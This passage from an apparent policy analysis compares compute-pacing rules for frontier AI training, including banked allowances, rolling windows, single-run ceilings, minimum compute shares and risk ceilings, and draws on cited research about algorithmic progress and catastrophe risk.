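| 1 a month, bank of 3 | 6 | 9 | 15 | 9 | 21 | 0 | Running bank balance |
| New: 1 a month, bank of 1.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 13.5 | 10.5 | 22.5 | 0 | Running bank balance |
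| New: 12 in any 12 months, 6 in any 3 | 6 | 12 | 12 | 4.5 | 16.5 | 7.5 | Daily use |

Under every rule that uses only totals over a year or longer, a developer can still finish a 12-unit run in as little as three months. These rules control how soon the developer can repeat the run, which does little for a regulator worried about the next model. They also force the longest stops.

When allowances arrive steadily and the bank is small, a 12-unit run takes 12 months minus one month for each unit in the bank, and the developer never has to stop completely. Like a bank of 3 units, the two-window rule permits 6 units in three months, but it permits more over six months and less over a year. It also makes the developer stop for most of the year after a 12-unit run.

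### Large runs and long runs

A 12-unit run that takes three months at full speed is similar in length to runs developers have done. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days.

But a developer rarely wants to give most of its chips to one run. Josh You, an analyst at the research organization Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. He told Transformer that a run of 10^27 operations would have used around half of them for three months, which he called "pretty irresponsible" because the company also needed chips for customers and experiments. If the developer in the example could spare only half of its hardware, a 12-unit run would take six months even with no rule, and the developer could use only 12 units, not 24, in a six-month surge around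 New Year. The table therefore shows what a determined developer could do, which may be much more than an ordinary developer would do.

Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It estimates that runs longer than about 8.6 months (range 6.1 to 14.2) make little economic sense, because a developer that waits can start with better chips and algorithms. On current trends, frontier runs will reach that limit around 2027.

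In nine months the developer could use 36 units with unlimited banking, 24 under a calendar account, 21 with monthly allowances that last a year, and 12 with a bank of 3. If developers won't train one model for longer than nine months, a smoothing rule limits the size of their models as well as the pace of training.

Developers might, however, become willing to train for longer. The estimate assumes that a developer gives up nothing by starting later. Under a small bank limit, a developer that waits loses most of the allowances it receives in the meantime, so it may as well use them on a long run, even if the early part relies on older methods. Epoch AI also thinks developers can, with some engineering effort, add new chips during a run, so they would not have to finish on the hardware they started with.

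A developer can pause a large run, but has little to sell until the model is finished. Under the yearly rolling window, a 24-unit run has to stop for nine months. With a bank limit of 3, the run takes six months longer overall but never has to stop. The slower run could be easier to organize, because the developer can set aside about a quarter of its chips for it and use the rest for customers throughout.

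### Experiments and continuing training

Most research and development (R&D) compute doesn't go into final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that the final runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese developers. The rest pays for experiments, data generation and models that the companies never release. These are shares of spending, and final runs keep their chips busier than experiments do, so their share of computing operations is probably higher.

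The regulator therefore has to decide which runs an allowance covers. If it covers only final runs, most of a developer's research is exempt. The developer can also call a run an experiment and then release the resulting model, or do part of the final run's training in a supposed experiment.

If allowances cover all research compute, the smoothing rules have much less effect on final runs. A developer that split its 12 units as OpenAI did in 2024 would use about 1.15 units a year on final runs. That is nine days of training at full speed, which a bank of 1.5 units covers. The developer could also stop experimenting for a year and put all 12 units into one run about ten times its usual size, while its total use stayed steady. This would be risky because developers need experiments to choose a good method before they commit to a large run, but one that had already done the experiments could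 try it.

Reinforcement learning raises a different problem. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it to favor the attempts that score well. It usually follows pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text. Transformer reported in 2025 that the cost of later training was becoming comparable to that of pretraining.

A developer can continue reinforcement learning in small steps for as long as it likes. Issuing allowances steadily suits this well, while a nine-month stop would interrupt it. But it is hard to define when such a run ends, so developers could easily avoid a rule that depends on when a run starts or finishes. Metering all training daily avoids this problem. It still requires distinguishing reinforcement learning from serving customers, even though much of reinforcement learning consists of running the model, which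 the same chips also do to serve customers.

### A ceiling on single runs

None of the rules in the table sets a maximum model size. With an allowance of 1 unit a month and a bank of 3, the developer can train a 36-unit model in 33 months or a 60-unit model in 57. The bank limit only delays such models, though the nine-month estimate suggests that many developers would lose interest in training them.

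A regulator that considers models above a certain size unsafe needs a separate ceiling on single runs. If M is the ceiling, C is the compute used to train a model and P is the compute already embodied in the model it started from, the rule is

C + P ≤ M.

The term P matters because developers often start a training run from an existing model. Without it, a developer under a 12-unit ceiling could train a 12-unit model, start another 12-unit run from it, and end up with a 24-unit model without breaking the rule.

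A ceiling doesn't replace the periodic limit either. As with Nardo's ceiling, a developer could train several models of the permitted size one after another, so the periodic limit is still needed to stop a quick series of smaller jumps. The ceiling stops a single large jump, even when a developer gives up its experiments for one huge run, which no limit on total use can prevent.

Training on a larger model's outputs is harder to count. A small model can gain some of the larger model's abilities this way with much less compute. This matters less if every model is below the same ceiling, but a developer could still train on the outputs of models that predate the rule or come from countries outside it.

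### How far compute limits slow algorithmic progress

Pacing rules are meant to slow the growth of AI capabilities by limiting compute, but capabilities also depend on algorithms. If developers can discover better algorithms with very little compute, progress may remain fast even if they spread their compute use perfectly evenly over time.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides the most direct evidence. It catalogs 36 pretraining innovations used in the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, it adds up the operations in the original paper's experiments and estimates the capacity of the hardware. About half of the innovations would have fit under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or under a limit of eight H100 chips.

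Barnett also describes budgets that reset at regular intervals, such as 10^21 operations a month. The experiments behind the Transformer, the design used by nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 operations, or 4% of that monthly budget. FlashAttention, a faster way to compute one of the Transformer's steps, took 62%. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations, though one of these, a method for dividing training among many chips, needed hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s. A limit on total operations would hardly affect research of this kind, whether or not it prevented surges.

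These figures leave out failed experiments, unpublished work at the leading companies and most later tests at larger scale. They also treat every innovation as equally important. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would probably have used it more carefully. Among innovations that used a non-negligible amount of compute, the amount used has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If this continues, the median will reach 10^24 operations by 2028, so a limit that would have had little effect in the past could have a larger one in the future.

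Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, reach a much more encouraging result for pacing. They model an AI system's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a person) that the system completes half the time. The horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. Efficiency grows with experimental compute, although new ideas get harder to find. Write g for a growth rate and suppose that training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute. After a transition of some months, the model gives

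g(horizon) = c × g(research compute),

where c is a constant. If compute grows half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast.

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI (2026). If all research compute had grown at that rate, Nardo's limit of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year would cut the growth of the time horizon to a little under 30% of its previous rate, lengthening the paper's historical doubling time from seven months to about two years. If the allowance stayed at 12 units forever, growth would eventually stop.

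This depends heavily on Whitfill and colleagues' stated assumption, in their main model, that compute is the only input that limits algorithmic progress. The model excludes a feedback loop in which AI systems improve software without more compute. They tested one part of it on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members differ in compute but share nearly the same algorithms. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly in line with the logarithm of compute. That supports the link between compute and capability, but the test did not measure how much compute it takes to find a new algorithm.

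The evidence is mixed on whether research labor can replace compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that the two are strong substitutes in its baseline model, so AI researchers could speed up progress with a fixed amount of compute. When the model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, they become strong complements, and extra labor achieves little without extra compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also treats experimental compute as a possible bottleneck but doesn't settle the question.

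A one-time cut in compute may also set a developer back less than a lower growth rate would. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that leading American developers have about 16 times the compute of Chinese ones, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen times the compute is four doublings, so if each contributes equally, each is worth a little over three months. At today's pace, a surge from a 12-unit run to a 24-unit one would then bring a capability forward by about three months. Under Nardo's limit, the same surge would undo 18 months of pacing.

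Surges therefore matter most if algorithmic progress depends on large experiments. If small experiments are enough, smoothing compute use still prevents sudden jumps in model size, but no periodic compute limit will do much to slow algorithmic progress.

### A speed limit on capability

Some proposals have no periodic budget, including the waiting period that Amodei favors and a proposal from economic theory. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) ask how a regulator should control a developer that may know more than the regulator does and may care less about harm.

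In the model, a technology has a level that can rise but never fall. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody knows which at the start. People learn about it by raising the level and by waiting. The developer learns at least as much as the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks than society is, because it gains disproportionately from good outcomes or bears too little of the harm from bad ones.

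The regulator sets a cap for each date, based on what it has learned by then. The developer may choose any level up to the cap without paying anything, and may not exceed it. If ℓₜ is the level at date t and ℓ̄ₜ is the cap, the rule is

ℓₜ ≤ ℓ̄ₜ.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the cap with the best guaranteed outcome follows the path the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology directly. Across all the preferences and ways of learning that their model allows the developer, the outcome is at least as good as under direct control. This is because a risk-seeking developer has no reason to stay below the cap unless it has learned something worrying or expects to learn something useful, and in those cases its caution also benefits society.

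They also prove, for a finite number of technology levels, that no other rule with this guarantee is time-consistent. A rule is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where another rule would be at least as good in every case and better in some. Time consistency matters for pacing because, without it, a regulator under pressure may relax a limit just when it begins to bind.

The speed limit caps the level a developer can reach by each date, so a developer that has stayed below the cap can catch up later. If the level is the total compute the developer has used, this amounts to unlimited banking without borrowing. For example, if the cap rises by 1 unit a month, a developer that trains nothing for two years can then train at full speed for eight months and use 32 units. If the level is instead the size of the developer's largest model, the rule is a ceiling on single runs that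 rises over time, and there are no allowances to save.

The model can permit such jumps because it assumes that the harm and what people can learn depend only on the level and the date, so people learn nothing from a year at an intermediate level that they would miss by jumping past it. If safety researchers need months with each generation of models, that assumption fails and the theorem no longer shows that catching up is harmless. The model also has only one developer, so it doesn't address a race between companies, and it doesn't show how a regulator should work out the right cap in practice.

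### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes limiting capability research by reserving compute for other purposes. In its example, each company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable.

Auditors with extensive access to the company would check that the work for customers was genuine. The company would publish the code and results of its safety work, with some exceptions, so that any advance in capabilities would also help its competitors. It is often unclear whether a safety project also improves capabilities, and with this rule auditors would not have to decide. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a safety share of about 5% and raising it once the publication rules work.

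Companies could still save progress in the form of data. The AI Futures Project warns that under a stricter version of the proposal, a temporary pause in which all compute serves customers, companies might generate training data in advance and use it later. A similar problem can arise under an allowance scheme if generating data doesn't count as training. A developer could generate data while it waits for allowances and get more from each unit when it trains, and no bank limit would apply to the stored data. A regulator could count data generation as training when it happens, but it would have to distinguish this from ordinary use of the model. The proposal deals with a related loophole by having companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data.

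The shares also need an averaging period, which the proposal doesn't give. Suppose the regulator averages over a calendar year. A company could serve customers with 70% of its compute all year and use the other 30% for safety research from January to October, then for capability research in November and December. Its averages would be 70% for customers, 25% for safety research and 5% for capability research. Yet for two months its capability research would run at six times the intended pace. If it then used the next year's capability share in January and February, it could keep this up for four months.

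With averaging over a rolling week, the same burst would last little more than a day. A much shorter period would be awkward because customers' use of AI varies by the hour. The regulator would again need daily records, but now divided by purpose.

Unlike a yearly allowance, a fixed share limits surges even with a long averaging period, because customers expect service every day and a company can't easily take most of its chips away from them for three months. But the compute left for capability research still grows as fast as the company's hardware. The AI Futures Project also points out that a fixed share adds most of its extra time at lower capability levels, when slowing down is less valuable. It therefore prefers a limit on assessed risk, if independent assessors can apply it competently.

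### Fixed dates or fixed risk

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares these approaches in a model of the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that surpasses top experts at almost everything. If development proceeds at full speed, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. These figures are judgments taken from the AI Futures Project, so the results illustrate how the rules work and are not forecasts.

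The monthly danger depends on capability F, the speed at which it rises v, and accumulated safety knowledge S:

danger = [h(F) + k(F) × v] × e^(−S).

The term h is the danger of having a model of that capability in use for a month, and k is the danger of each step to a stronger model.

Compute allowances, like other rules that set compute use in advance, fix the dates when capabilities arrive, whatever safety research achieves. That makes them easier to plan around than a risk ceiling, but they give no assurance about the level of risk, which depends on how productive the research is. Under a risk ceiling, the developer has to wait until safety research has caught up. Gan sets a ceiling that delays development by a year if research is as productive as he assumes, and by 25 months if it is half as productive.

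The rules also require different evidence. Minimum shares require the regulator to classify compute, and a delay on using new models for research requires it to know which models researchers are using. A risk ceiling requires a reliable estimate of the danger, which is far harder to obtain than a measurement of compute use.

The model supports some flexibility because a surge can reduce risk if a faster developer faces the same total danger from each step but spends less time with each dangerous AI model. Even if safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start followed by development with the larger stock of chips lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. This is because the current AI model is not very dangerous during the pause, and the developer then passes more quickly through the dangerous levels. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the chance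 of catastrophe.

Gan notes that this result assumes the danger of a step rises only in proportion to speed. If two steps taken at once are more than twice as dangerous as two taken separately, catching up quickly could add risk. The same doubt applies to the speed limit.

A long safety pause doesn't always require a large bank of saved allowances. Under another policy in the paper, the developer puts all its compute into safety research for up to a year and then follows its original capability path one year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so it can repeat the original research with one eighth of its chips instead of half. If its allowance stays constant or rises on a published schedule, the developer can repeat its old training plan using new allowances. It needs saved allowances only to make up the lost year.

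### The choice between flexibility and strict smoothing

Failed runs are the best argument for flexibility. The failed run in the earlier example, in which the developer lost 6 units, delays the finished model by six weeks under the three-year account, six months under steady issue with a bank of either 1.5 or 3 units, nine months under the two-window rule, and ten and a half months under a calendar account. The delay with a small bank is therefore much longer than under a three-year account, but shorter than under most of the yearly rules.

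Outages are less of a problem. Suppose the developer is using 1 unit a month as it arrives when a power failure stops its chips for a month. A bank of 1.5 units can hold the unused unit, and the spare hardware can use it up in ten days. The run still finishes on time unless the outage comes at the very end. A developer training at full speed has no spare hardware and loses the whole month.

Strict smoothing can waste hardware, because three quarters of the chips can't train at any given time. But a developer can sell steady capacity to customers more easily than capacity that disappears for three months and returns for nine. Smooth training therefore wastes less hardware than a rule that forces long stops, as long as customers want the chips. Without that demand, the chips stay idle under either rule, and the developer would do better to buy fewer.

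Strict smoothing gives the regulator more time to intervene. At full speed, the second half of a 12-unit run takes six weeks. If the allowance is issued steadily, the second half takes six months, during which researchers can test the unfinished model and the regulator can correct a faulty meter or stop the run. But smoothing can't prevent developers from using their spare chips for a surge after the rule ends. The AI Futures Project warns that compute withheld from capability research under an international agreement could make AI advance very fast if the agreement collapsed.

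The safe amount of flexibility depends partly on how often frontier runs fail badly, and there is little public evidence on this. Denain and Wu mention failed jobs, debugging and waiting between experiments as reasons research chips are often idle, but those are mostly small interruptions. If a typical failure costs a few weeks of training, a bank of 1.5 to 3 units is enough. If developers regularly lose half of a large run, the regulator would need a larger bank or a way to lend allowances.

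It also depends on whether rapid progress is dangerous in itself. If only the final level of capability matters, the regulator can let developers catch up freely and rely on a cap on each training run. If people need time with each new model to find its faults, a surge removes that time even when total compute stays the same. Regulators could test this by recording how long evaluators take to find serious problems in new models, and whether they find fewer when models arrive close together.

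Finally, the regulator has to know how much of a developer's compute it can classify. If meters can separate training from running models for customers, and count experiments and data generation as training, a low limit on banked allowance will restrain most surges. Otherwise, a developer can move work into whatever category the rule doesn't count, and a limit on its hardware may work better than any allowance.
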